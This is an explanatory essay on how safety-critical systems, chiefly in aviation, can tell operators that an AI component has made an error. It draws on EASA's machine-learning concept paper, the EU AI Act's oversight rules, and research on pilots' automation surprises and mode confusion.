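# Telling the operator that an AI component has erred: design for safety-critical operation

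## What the requirement asks and what counts as an error

Pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and clinicians increasingly work alongside AI components. An AI component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training data or another AI technique, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote one by one. A component that is right almost all the time can still be wrong occasionally, and in a cockpit or control room somebody then has to find out soon enough to act. That person is usually the operator, who uses or supervises the system while it runs. European aviation texts use the term "end user" instead.

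In aviation, the starting point is Issue 2 of the *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. Its objective HF-30 is a single sentence about informing the end user of an error. The sentence does not specify whose error, and EASA gives no method for meeting the objective, so a designer has to decide both.

Suppose a camera system at an airport checks the runway for debris before each aircraft movement. Its AI component classifies the pictures and reports either "clear" or "debris" to an operator, who can close the runway. The system makes 10,000 checks a month and is wrong in 1 of every 1,000, or 10 times a month. These numbers are invented, but Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the detection of debris on runways among the concrete uses of AI in aviation.

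The ten errors may not be equally serious. If the component reports "clear" while a strip of tyre lies on the runway, an aircraft may hit it at speed. If it reports "debris" where there is only a dark patch of rubber, the airport needlessly closes the runway for some minutes. Both are errors, but a designer may reasonably devote far more effort to the first.

### Errors and failures

A failure is the loss or degradation of a function, as when a camera loses power or the program crashes. An error is a wrong output or action, and it can occur even when every camera works and the program runs exactly as its developers built it. For example, the AI component might classify a strip of tyre on wet asphalt as a shadow. EASA's glossary makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "can no longer function as intended", and adds in a note that errors may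 cause failures but do not count as failures.

The distinction matters because the two need different detectors. A dead camera sends no picture, and an ordinary self-test will find it. Run the same self-test during the tyre error and it finds nothing, since every part is working. To catch the error the system needs a monitor: a function that checks the AI component's inputs or outputs during operation and can raise an alert. An alert is a signal meant to draw the operator's attention to a condition and, where needed, to an action. (The word "debris" on the operator's screen is the AI component's ordinary output. An alert, in this sense, would tell the operator that the output itself is suspect.)

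The boundary between failure and error is not perfectly clear. EASA counts malfunction as failure, along with loss of function, so a component that misreads every picture after a bad software update has arguably failed. Failures can also produce errors, as when dirt on a lens degrades the picture and the component starts reporting "clear" too often. A single wrong answer from a sound component is clearly an error. EASA recognises this case in its glossary entry on "redress by design", which covers mechanisms to detect and rectify "wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system".

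### Whose error it is

The operator can also make errors, such as closing the wrong one of two parallel runways after the AI component correctly reports debris. A system that shows the chosen runway on a map and prompts the operator to confirm it might catch this mistake.

The two kinds of error often occur in sequence. The AI component wrongly reports "clear", the operator accepts the report without looking at the picture, and the aircraft proceeds. EASA would class the operator's part as an error of commission, which it describes as trusting an AI-generated outcome without critically evaluating it. EASA also expects errors of omission, where the operator believes the system is doing a task that is assigned to the operator. At the invented airport, that task could be checking the last hundred metres of runway, which are outside the cameras' view. EASA also expects slips, such as pressing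 "accept" out of habit, to matter more as operators spend more of their time acknowledging and approving what a system presents.

An investigator may well record such an event as human error. For the designer, that label hides the earlier error, which was the AI component's wrong "clear". The operator would not have accepted the "clear" if they had known it was wrong.

### Four situations

When the AI component makes an error, the monitor may or may not detect it, and the operator may or may not detect it, which gives four possible situations.

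| | The operator detects the error | The operator does not detect the error |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor detects the error** | The operator can act, provided that enough time remains. | The system holds the information but the operator lacks it. Perhaps the alert went unnoticed, or the operator misread or dismissed it, or the system wrote the error to a log and displayed nothing. |
| **The monitor does not detect the error** | The operator finds it from other evidence: the camera picture, a look out of the window, a pilot's radio call. | The error stands. Somebody discovers it at the next inspection, or after an aircraft has hit the debris. |

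Some arithmetic shows why all four deserve attention. Let *N* be the number of errors in a month, *d* the share that the monitor detects, *a* the share of those that the operator takes in from the alert, and *u* the share of the remaining errors that the operator finds unaided. The errors that the operator never learns of are then

*N* × [ *d* (1 − *a*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *u*) ].

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *d* is 0.8, *a* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.1. Of the 10 errors in an average month, the monitor and the operator both detect 7.2, the monitor alone detects 0.8, the operator alone detects 0.2, and neither detects 1.8. The operator therefore does not learn of 2.6 errors a month, and more than two thirds of those triggered no alert. A perfect alert, with *a* equal to 1, would reduce the 2.6 to 1.8. Helping the operator find half of the errors that the monitor misses would achieve the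 same reduction without changing the alert. The formula treats the shares as fixed, which is optimistic, because an operator who relies on the monitor may look less carefully, and *u* may fall.

The table also leaves out the month's other 9,990 checks, in which the AI component was right. The monitor can raise a false alert on any of them.

### The older rule: CS 25.1302

EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes already included a rule about errors, CS 25.1302. As Issue 2 quotes it, installed equipment must, as far as practicable, enable the flight crew to manage errors that arise from their interactions with the equipment. The rule covers the kinds of interaction reasonably expected in service, "assuming the flight crew is acting in good faith". It excludes errors of skill in manual flying.

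This rule on crew error requires the manufacturer to build equipment that tolerates a pilot's wrong entry. The passage does not address equipment that gives the pilot a wrong answer. The rule concerns aeroplanes, so it does not apply to a camera system beside a runway. EASA cites it as an illustration at the start of the chapter on error management in Issue 2, and most of what follows also emphasises human error.

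### What HF-29 and HF-30 cover

Issue 2 consists largely of numbered objectives for the "applicant", the organisation that seeks approval for a system. EASA supplements many of them with an anticipated means of compliance, a method it expects to accept for showing that the applicant has met the objective. None of this is binding yet. EASA offers the objectives as a first usable set and says they are not definitive or detailed guidance.

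The chapter's introduction predicts that AI will bring new types of error, from the end user or from the way people and AI work together. One sentence adds that errors resulting directly from the AI-based system should also be considered. But the objectives mostly concern the end user. HF-26 addresses end-user errors caused by poor design. A note refers the AI's own errors to the chapter on learning assurance, the work by which a developer shows that a trained model meets its requirements. HF-27 covers errors in teamwork, such as confusion over who is doing which task. HF-28 says the system should tolerate end-user errors.

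Under HF-29, the applicant should design the system so that, "in case the end user makes an error", there are opportunities to detect it. The methods EASA suggests all address user errors: showing or reading back an input before acting on it, displaying an error message when an entry has the wrong form, and flagging an expected step that the user did not take. These methods would help an operator who closes the wrong runway, but not one who receives a wrong "clear" from the system.

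Under HF-30, "once an error is detected", the system should provide "efficient means to inform the end user". Here "end user" no longer describes who made the error, only who should be told about it. EASA gives means of compliance for each of HF-26 to HF-29 but none for HF-30.

One can read HF-30 narrowly, as the second half of HF-29, so that it covers only telling users about their own errors once the system has detected them. The order of the two objectives supports this reading, as does the note under HF-26, which refers readers elsewhere for the AI's errors. A wider reading would also cover the AI component's errors. The chapter's introduction supports the wider reading, and the narrow one makes HF-30 almost redundant, because the methods under HF-29 already include error messages that inform users of their own mistakes. The wider reading seems the better basis for a design, though the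 text does not settle which is correct.

Even on the wider reading, the objective has a large gap because it applies only after detection. An applicant whose system has no monitor, and so never detects an error of its AI component, would satisfy the wording of HF-30. The objective covers only the two of the four situations in which the monitor has detected something, and by the arithmetic above, most of the unnoticed errors fall in the other two.

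### What else Issue 2 offers, and what it leaves to the designer

Some other parts of Issue 2 go further, and the most instructive are the objectives on spoken language. Where an operator talks to the system, EASA wants the system to be able to detect that it has misinterpreted the speaker and to have several ways of correcting this, such as repeating the message or asking for clarification. The system should also keep some measure of how well it is interpreting speech. When its precision is no longer good enough, it should announce that it intends to suspend speech and make clear which other means of interaction will take over. These objectives are close to a full specification for telling an operator about an AI component's errors, but they apply only to speech. Issue 2 sets out nothing as specific for a component that classifies pictures of a runway.

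The chapter on safety risk mitigation mentions real-time monitoring of the AI component's output, with a traditional backup system to take over if necessary. EASA presents this as one possible way to address residual risk when the applicant cannot fully meet the objectives on explainability and learning assurance. The applicant determines whether a given system needs it.

Four other objectives cover failures. The system should diagnose a failure and present the relevant information (HF-31), propose a solution (HF-32), help the end user to carry it out (HF-33), and tell the end user that logs of failures exist for later analysis (HF-34). The guidance under HF-31 is much more detailed than the guidance under HF-30. Users should learn what went wrong, why, and how it affects the results, and EASA gives "inaccurate predictions" as one possible effect. Visual or auditory alerts should draw the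 user's attention, in line with existing alerting rules such as CS 25.1322. A designer can apply much of this to errors, but a monitor that compares the camera's answer with a radar return may establish that the two disagree without being able to diagnose why, or even which of them is wrong.

So the designer has to decide which errors of the AI component matter enough to detect, what will detect them, and how certain the monitor must be before it interrupts anyone. "Efficient" also needs a testable definition. For the runway, it might mean that in at least 19 of 20 simulated trials (another invented figure), when the monitor finds a "clear" report unreliable, the operator knows this before the next aircraft enters the runway. The design must also provide for errors the monitor misses, which HF-30 does not address.

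It would be sensible to put such a reading to the authority early. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) recommended early, non-binding technical exchanges about new uses of AI. It suggested that authorities ask applicants, among other things, how the design handles alerts and override, and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA also warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

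### EASA's AI levels

The harm an error can do before anyone notices depends on who acts on the output. EASA sorts AI-based systems into levels by the function the system performs and the authority the end user keeps. Authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Issue 2 gives guidance for levels 1A to 2B. The right-hand column shows what the invented runway system would look like at each level.

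| Level | What the system does | Authority of the end user | The runway system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the acquisition or analysis of information | Full | It reports "clear" or "debris" and marks the spot on the picture. |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the choice between courses of action | Full | It recommends closing the runway or keeping it open. |
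| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, under the end user's direction | Full | It closes the runway itself, and the operator can check and reverse every closure. |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions in relative independence, under supervision | Partial | It decides on some closures, shares its picture of the situation with the operator and redistributes tasks as traffic changes. |

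The example as first described, in which the system reports and the operator decides, is at level 1A. Adding a recommendation moves it to 1B, even if there are only two options. The level reflects the system's highest capability and is fixed for the life of the design. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

At levels 1A and 1B, a wrong "clear" normally does harm only if a person accepts it. At level 2, the system may already have acted. EASA sets a strong prerequisite for level 2 that the end user can intervene in every decision or action of the system, but an operator has no reason to reverse a decision that looks correct, so the ability to override is little use without some means of learning when to use it. EASA also expects errors of commission to become more likely with each step from 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B, so operators are less likely to know when to override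 at the higher levels, where they need to know it more.

Level 3, advanced automation, is above these. At level 3A, the end user's authority is limited and begins "upon alerting", so no operator is ready to catch an error that the monitor misses.

### Where the rules stand

EASA has been turning the concept papers into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. EASA's summary describes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. The full title, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reproduces, includes "associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material", so a document of this kind could provide the method that HF-30 lacks.

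Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Aerodromes should be among those areas, because EASA's terms of reference for the task name the aerodromes regulation and the framework for safety-related aerodrome equipment. The exact duties for a real counterpart of the runway system would probably not be clear until that second proposal.

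On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for consultation, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

EASA's summary of the NPA and its announcement of Issue 3 do not mention HF-30, so it is unclear whether EASA kept the objective, reworded it or gave it a means of compliance in either document. Anyone who designs to the Issue 2 wording should first compare it with the full texts of the NPA and Issue 3.

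The broader statements around the NPA point towards the wider reading. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists unintended behaviour and uncertain outcomes among the challenges the proposal addresses, and says that operators must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says more bluntly in the same article that an AI system at the limits of the conditions it was designed for may offer a made-up solution with no indication of this to the end user.

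Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act also contains Article 14, on human oversight. HF-30 covers the steps from a detected error to a message to the operator. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people who oversee it can detect anomalies themselves and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It therefore covers a case that HF-30 does not, in which the monitor misses the error and only the operator can find it. On the wider reading of HF-30, an applicant who builds only a good alert would partly meet that requirement but would still have work to do under Article 14.

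These duties apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA is writing the aviation version through the NPA. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, so the deadline for a project outside aviation is the one in the amended text, not the one in the Act as first published.

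## Why operators miss what an automated system is doing

Airline pilots have for decades done the kind of oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. They supervise an autopilot and a flight management computer that can handle nearly all of a normal flight. Since about 1980, researchers have studied how well this works. The automation they studied followed rules written by engineers and had no learned components, but the studies explain how a skilled person can sit in front of a system and not know what it is doing.

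### Modes and surprises

A mode is a state in which the system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. An autopilot in vertical speed mode, for example, makes the aircraft climb at the rate set on a dial, while in altitude hold mode it keeps the aircraft level. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers who put the total number of thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical transport aircraft at about 25. Mode awareness is the operator's knowledge of which mode the system is in and what it will do next in that mode.

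An automation surprise occurs when operators discover that the system is doing something they did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, also include cases where the system fails to act. They take the term from a 1997 handbook chapter they wrote with Billings. Extending an earlier list by the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener, they list questions that pilots ask at such moments, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

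Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, drew evidence for this account from pilots' operational experiences with the flight management system, the computer that stores the flight plan and can steer the aircraft along it, and from an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of it. They later collected reports from Airbus A320 pilots, who also described being surprised by their automation. The A320's automation had more autonomy and authority than that of the first generation of computerised cockpits, the only generation earlier studies had covered.

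Woods and Sarter compare the evidence to a funnel, with many breakdowns in coordination between crew and automation in full simulator flights, occasional and usually harmless ones in airline service, and a few that contribute to near misses or accidents. For *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) surveyed airline pilots in the Netherlands and estimated roughly three surprises per pilot per year. In 90% of the reported cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and pilots reported damage in only one. Some breakdowns are far more serious. According to the accident report that Rosenkrans cites, the crew of an A320 that crashed in France in 1992 unintentionally commanded a very steep descent because they believed that a different vertical mode was active.

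### How a surprise develops

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, examines a case from a NASA study by Palmer. Twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and Palmer recorded five departures from assigned altitude.

This case involves two autopilot functions, an altitude limit and a levelling mode. The pilot can set a target altitude and arm the limit so that the aircraft climbs no further. Near the target, the autopilot automatically enters the levelling mode, rounds off the climb and levels out. When it enters this mode, it switches the altitude limit off. The cockpit labels for the limit and the mode are ALT and ALT CAP, which are easy to confuse.

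The crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000, which armed the limit, and selected a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he changed to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered the mode that levels the aircraft off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute.

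Slightly earlier, this would only have changed how the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet. Now it took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and since the limit was already off, nothing remained to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, with the altitude warning sounding. The captain was also wrong about the cause, because the limit had armed and the autopilot had then switched it off automatically.

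The case follows a sequence that Woods and Sarter found repeatedly. It often begins with what they call an indirect mode change, in which the system changes its own status because of its internal logic, the conditions it senses, or its interpretation of something the pilot did. The mode display shows the change, but only by a small sign. In the MD-88, the pilot could recognise the dangerous combination only from a window that had gone from "ALT" to blank, which nobody could have read in a tenth of a second. From then on, what the crew expects differs from what the system will do. Crews generally discover the difference when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays.

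By then there may not be enough time to recover. An airliner 500 feet too high may have entered airspace assigned to another aircraft.

A pilot's report from December 2007, which Rosenkrans reproduces, shows the same sequence in airline service. A Boeing 737 was turning to an assigned heading when it flew into the wake of another aircraft. The autoflight system's roll mode changed from the one that follows the selected heading to control wheel steering. Neither pilot noticed the change or saw that the aircraft had turned past its heading. An air traffic controller noticed the deviation after it had reached about 70 degrees.

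Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also describe an escalation principle, under which people have to monitor, communicate and work out more when a situation becomes unusual or fast-moving. Automation that is hard to follow adds to their work at those times.

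### What pilots look at and what they notice

Pilots read the current mode from the flight mode annunciations, a group of short text labels on the main flight display. When a label changes, a green box briefly appears around it.

Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA, and Sarter and Wickens at the University of Illinois to find out whether pilots look at the mode labels. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two American airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator while the researchers recorded their eye movements. An experimenter played the second pilot. The flight included events that would disturb the automation, such as a runway change that deleted the take-off speeds and air traffic control instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed path. The researchers also artificially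 changed a mode label at three points, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot would notice. Afterwards each pilot took a test of their understanding of the automation.

The pilots looked at basic flight parameters much more than at the mode labels. They frequently failed to check a mode they had selected themselves, or to notice one that had changed automatically. In other cases they read the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's path.

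Rosenkrans quotes a 2004 report, co-written by Mumaw, that put the share of mode changes pilots miss at 30–40% despite the green box. The quotation attributes the figure to "Boeing research" in general, without tying it to the 747 flights. Rosenkrans also cites a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers made the vertical mode change without any command. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path. Because this result measures flight-path deviation, the 11 could include pilots who noticed the change but misjudged it.

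The earlier arithmetic for the invented runway system assumed that the operator takes in 90% of the monitor's alerts and so never learns of 2.6 errors a month. If operators took in only 60–70%, in line with the figures above, that number would rise to between 4.2 and 5.0. The comparison is rough, because a designer can make an alert much harder to overlook than a mode label that reports a status. Still, it suggests that a designer who plans to report errors by changing a word on a status display should not assume 90%.

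Eye movements only partly explain why operators miss what an automated system is doing, because a person can look at a label without taking it in. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, therefore treat monitoring as making sense of the situation, which includes more than scanning the instruments. On this view, pilots' knowledge determines where they look. For example, a pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself has little reason to check whether it has.

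The problem is old, but the evidence on it is still thin. In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) reviewed the literature for the US Federal Aviation Administration and held focus groups with twelve aviation professionals. She found significant gaps in knowledge of effective scanning, and that guidance mostly states the desired outcome without explaining how pilots should achieve it.

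### What pilots know about the modes

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested airline pilots' knowledge by describing events in which a correctly working autopilot did something unexpected and asking the pilots to explain why. Of 202 completed questionnaires, 178 were usable. All the pilots received the take-off event, and half received each of the other events. The table shows the share of pilots who gave only sound explanations.

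| Event | Pilots who gave only sound explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam that leads to the runway and tries to capture it from the other side. | 83.1% |
| As the autopilot begins to level off, the pilot enters a new, lower altitude, and the aircraft keeps climbing. | 49.4% |
| Just after take-off, the pilot selects a new heading, and the aircraft continues straight ahead. | 48.3% |
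| The pilot enters a change of runway correctly, and the aircraft does not join the new approach. | 29.2% |
| The pilot programs the descent properly, and the aircraft misses the required altitudes. | 21.3% |

The second event closely resembles the MD-88 case. About half of the pilots could explain it, and 41.6% gave no sound explanation.

Mauro and colleagues attribute the pattern to complexity. The first event can also happen in manual flying, where a pilot who approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it. In the last two, the answer depends on how the flight management computer stores data and calculates a path, and the pilot cannot see most of this process. Neither flying experience, experience with automation, nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the results.

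The questionnaire included events that might not apply to a pilot's current aircraft, so it may understate what pilots know about their own cockpits. But these pilots, unlike the captain of the MD-88, already knew that something odd had happened and had time to think about it.

### The dispute over causes

Researchers disagree about why trained people miss changes in what an automated system is doing. One explanation concerns attention. In this literature, complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the habit of following a recommendation instead of looking for evidence. It can lead to errors of commission and to errors of omission, which here means missing an event that the automation did not point out. Both kinds of error occur among professional pilots and students, and among two-person crews and people working alone.

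In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in one model, which De Boer and Dekker summarise. An operator who trusts the automation too much gives it less attention and gradually loses track of the situation. As long as nothing goes visibly wrong, this tendency grows and the operator learns to be careless. A single bad experience can then reduce trust considerably.

The model depends on a standard for how much checking is enough, and Parasuraman and Manzey assume that an optimal division of attention exists. In practice the standard is hard to state. Suppose the operator of the runway system could verify a "clear" report by studying the picture for 20 seconds (an invented figure). Verifying all 10,000 checks would take more than 55 hours a month, to find at most 10 errors. An operator who verified one in twenty would find one error every two months on average,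 even if the picture always revealed the truth. After an accident, an investigator might call that operator complacent, although a manager who looked at the workload beforehand might well have approved that rate of checking.

The other explanation, which Donald Norman argued for in 1990, is that automation gives people too little feedback about what it is doing. Mauro and colleagues cite him for the point that a poor interface can cause surprises even when everything works. Woods and Sarter likewise regard a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between people and machine. They report that designers who were shown such breakdowns tended to answer that the system had performed as designed and that the human behaviour was "erratic". De Boer and Dekker go further, arguing that terms such as "complacency" explain nothing and only blame the operator.

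De Boer and Dekker also tried to test Parasuraman and Manzey's model against a rival by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, in which pilots continually fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large and they have to revise it. They reached pilots through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings, and received 200 questionnaires, 180 of which described a surprise. The median respondent was 38 years old and had 7,500 flying hours. Three of the questions distinguished between the two models.

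| Question about the last surprise | Expected under the complacency model | Expected under the rival model | What the pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system change? | It falls considerably. | It need not fall. | 59% reported no change, and 9% reported a fall in the upper half of the scale. |
| Who or what discovered it? | Often an alerting system or the other pilot | The pilot alone, once the mismatch is large enough | 89% the pilot, 7% an alerting system, 5% the other pilot |
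| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge. Pilots named too much trust 38 times and poor awareness 25 times. |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the rival model fits on all three points. The first result is fairly good evidence against the claim that one bad experience sharply reduces trust, though a pilot who has already had many surprises may have little unwarranted trust left to lose.

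The other two results are weaker. A survey of surprises includes only those that somebody discovered, and people tend to remember the ones they discovered themselves. The pilots were asked about moments when they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it is not very surprising that most had noticed the problem themselves.

The result on causes depends on two choices in the analysis. The first is how to classify "system malfunction", the cause pilots named most often. De Boer and Dekker count it as a sign that the pilot did not understand the system, reasoning that real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft. That is plausible, but the pilots did not report misunderstanding the system.

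The second choice is whether to calculate the percentages from events or from answers. Pilots could name several causes for each event, and they gave 315 answers for the 180 events. The 63% is a share of the events, but the paper's figures of 12% for too much trust and 8% for poor awareness are shares of the answers. As shares of the events, they are 21% and 14%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of the events, as the wording suggests, then slightly more pilots blamed too much trust than lack of knowledge, and the ranking no longer supports the rival model.

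Self-reports may not settle the matter, because an operator who has stopped checking may not know it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reports and note that nobody has yet established a strong link between poor monitoring and high self-reported trust. The lack of such a link is a difficulty for the complacency model, in which poor monitoring starts with too much trust.

Both explanations can be true of the same event. An operator may check rarely because the system is usually right, and may learn little from the checks because the display is poor. But the explanations lead to different remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey want to make users more resistant to complacency and bias, while the rival account suggests better preparation for ambiguous situations and, on De Boer and Dekker's reading, possibly redesign. A designer has more control over the display than over the operator's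 habits, so feedback is the natural place to start. A designer can also simplify the system. Rosenkrans, for example, describes a Boeing proposal for a new autoflight system with only seven modes.

### Searching for surprises at design time

Designers can find some surprises before building a simulator. Rushby treats a surprise as a mismatch between what the system does and what the operator thinks it does. He writes both down as state machines, which list the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. A program called a model checker then runs the two machines side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree.

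For the MD-88 case, Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: the pitch mode (vertical speed, constant airspeed, levelling or altitude hold) and whether the altitude limit is on. He left out the actual speeds and altitudes because the surprise comes from changes of mode.

The pilot's understanding needs only one variable, which is whether the aircraft is going to stop at the target altitude. In this simple picture, the pilot turns the limit on, and it stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The levelling mode does not appear. That is not a fault in itself, since a useful mental model leaves out details that the pilot does not need. The two machines agree as long as

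pilot expects to stop at the target ⇔ (altitude limit is on ∨ pitch mode is levelling),

where ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false, and ∨ means "or". The program searched for a sequence of events that breaks this rule and found one in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

| Event | Pitch mode | Altitude limit | Pilot expects to stop | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | Yes |
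| The pilot arms the limit. | Vertical speed | On | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the target altitude. | Levelling | Off | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed. | Vertical speed | Off | Yes | No |

This is essentially what happened to the captain. In the third row, the limit is already off, but the levelling mode will still stop the climb until the pilot's next ordinary action removes that protection.

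The method can also check repairs. Leveson and Palmer had examined the same case by hand and proposed keeping the limit on until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby added this change to his model, the program found a new surprise. If the pilot selected altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot would now cancel the limit, but the pilot would still expect it to work later.

He changed the design so that altitude hold only suspends the limit, and the program found another problem. A pilot who pressed the limit button again during the levelling mode would expect that to cancel the level-off, but the aircraft would continue with it. Finally, he made the button do nothing in that mode. The two machines then matched in all seven reachable states.

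The last repair depends heavily on the model of the pilot. The button now does nothing in that model as well, so the repair assumes that the pilot knows this. According to Rosenkrans, a team from NASA and Rockwell Collins used similar methods on a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet, and the problems it found included ignored operator inputs, hidden modes and missing feedback about the current mode.

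Rushby then modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment. With this rule, the machines failed to match in many places. He then added a cockpit light that shows whether the limit is on, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, no action by the pilot led to a surprise. The result holds only if the pilot looks at the light each time, and the eye-tracking study gives reason to doubt that pilots do.

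Rushby's method also requires the analyst to construct a plausible version of the pilot's mental model, perhaps from training materials, because nobody can read the real one directly. He does not claim that his description matches the real MD-88 autopilot, and his method does not cover overload or lapses of attention. He recommends using it alongside simulator trials, which use real people but cover only a few sequences of events. The program covers all of them, but with a very simple model of the pilot. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby later combined the search with simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013).

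The ordinary software around the runway system's AI component could cause the same kind of surprise. Suppose the system has five cameras and carries on with four when one fails its self-test. The screen still reads "clear", and a small symbol in the corner changes from 5 to 4. An operator who takes "clear" to mean that the whole runway is clear is now wrong about what the system is reporting. A search of the two state machines would find this at once, and the designer could then let the screen show "clear" only when all five cameras work.

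### What carries over to a learned component

Suppose all five cameras work, but the AI component mistakes a strip of tyre for a shadow. The system is in the same mode as a minute earlier, when it correctly reported "clear", and the status display has not changed. Mode labels cannot show this error, however large and bright they are, so even an operator with perfect mode awareness would miss it.

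A comparison of state machines would miss it for the same reason. The operator expects a report of "clear" or "debris", and the system gives one. A designer could add a rule that makes the report wrong at random, much as Rushby did for the pilot's memory, but finding a mismatch between the report and the runway would then reveal nothing new. The designer could instead use the search to check whether, after a wrong "clear", the next aircraft can enter the runway before the operator receives any other evidence. If it can, for instance at night when the camera pictures are not on the screen, the designer has found a situation in which the operator cannot catch the error.

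Training also helps less with AI components than with conventional automation. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots, for each mode, what the automation controls, which data it uses, what its target is and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. A pilot who learns that the levelling mode switches off the altitude limit can predict the MD-88 surprise every time. The operator of the runway system can learn similar facts about cameras and coverage, and perhaps that wet asphalt causes more errors than dry. But there may be no similar rule for predicting which particular pictures the AI component will get wrong.

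Runway operators discover a problem the same way pilots do, by noticing its effects. The MD-88 captain missed the mode change but saw the altitude pass 5,000 feet a little later. A runway operator is worse off because a wrong "clear" produces no such visible change. The operator may get no further sign of the error until a pilot reports debris by radio or an aircraft hits it.

The findings on attention probably also apply to learned components, though none of these experiments tested one. People look less at an indication that they expect to stay the same, and a component that is right 999 times in 1,000 gives them good reason to expect no change. Experiments in which people receive deliberately wrong advice from an AI system provide more direct evidence.

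The rules about modes still apply to everything around the AI component, such as a switch to night settings, the loss of a camera or a change to a backup. For these, the designer can make information the system already has easier to notice. When the component misclassifies something, the system has no information about the error to display unless a monitor first produces it.

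## How a system can detect that its AI component is wrong

Before building a monitor, a designer has to decide which errors it should look for. A simple table is enough, with a row for each error the AI component can make and columns for the harm it does and the evidence that could reveal it while the system is running. The evidence column takes the most thought. Three of the rows for the invented runway system, which makes 10,000 checks a month and gets 10 of them wrong, might look like this.

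| Error | Harm | Evidence that could reveal it during operation |
|---|---|---|
| The component reports "clear" when debris is on the runway. | An aircraft may hit the debris at speed. | A radar return from the spot; an object in an earlier picture that nobody has removed since; a pilot's radio call |
| The component reports "debris" when the runway is clear. | The airport closes the runway for some minutes. After several such closures, the operator may start to doubt correct reports. | No radar return; a second camera that shows nothing at the spot; an inspection driver who finds nothing |
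| The component correctly reports debris but marks the wrong spot. | The driver searches the wrong place, and the operator reopens a runway that still has debris on it. | Two cameras that place the object at different points; a radar return from somewhere else on the runway |

Writing the table reveals some awkward cases. A pilot's radio call is good evidence of debris, but the call may come from the aircraft that has just hit the debris. If a driver finds nothing, the runway may be clear, or the driver may have gone to the wrong place.

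No monitor will catch every error in such a table. If a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, the owner would install it instead of the AI, as the safety consultancy Adelard points out in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. A monitor therefore has to work from partial evidence, and each method below uses a different part of it.

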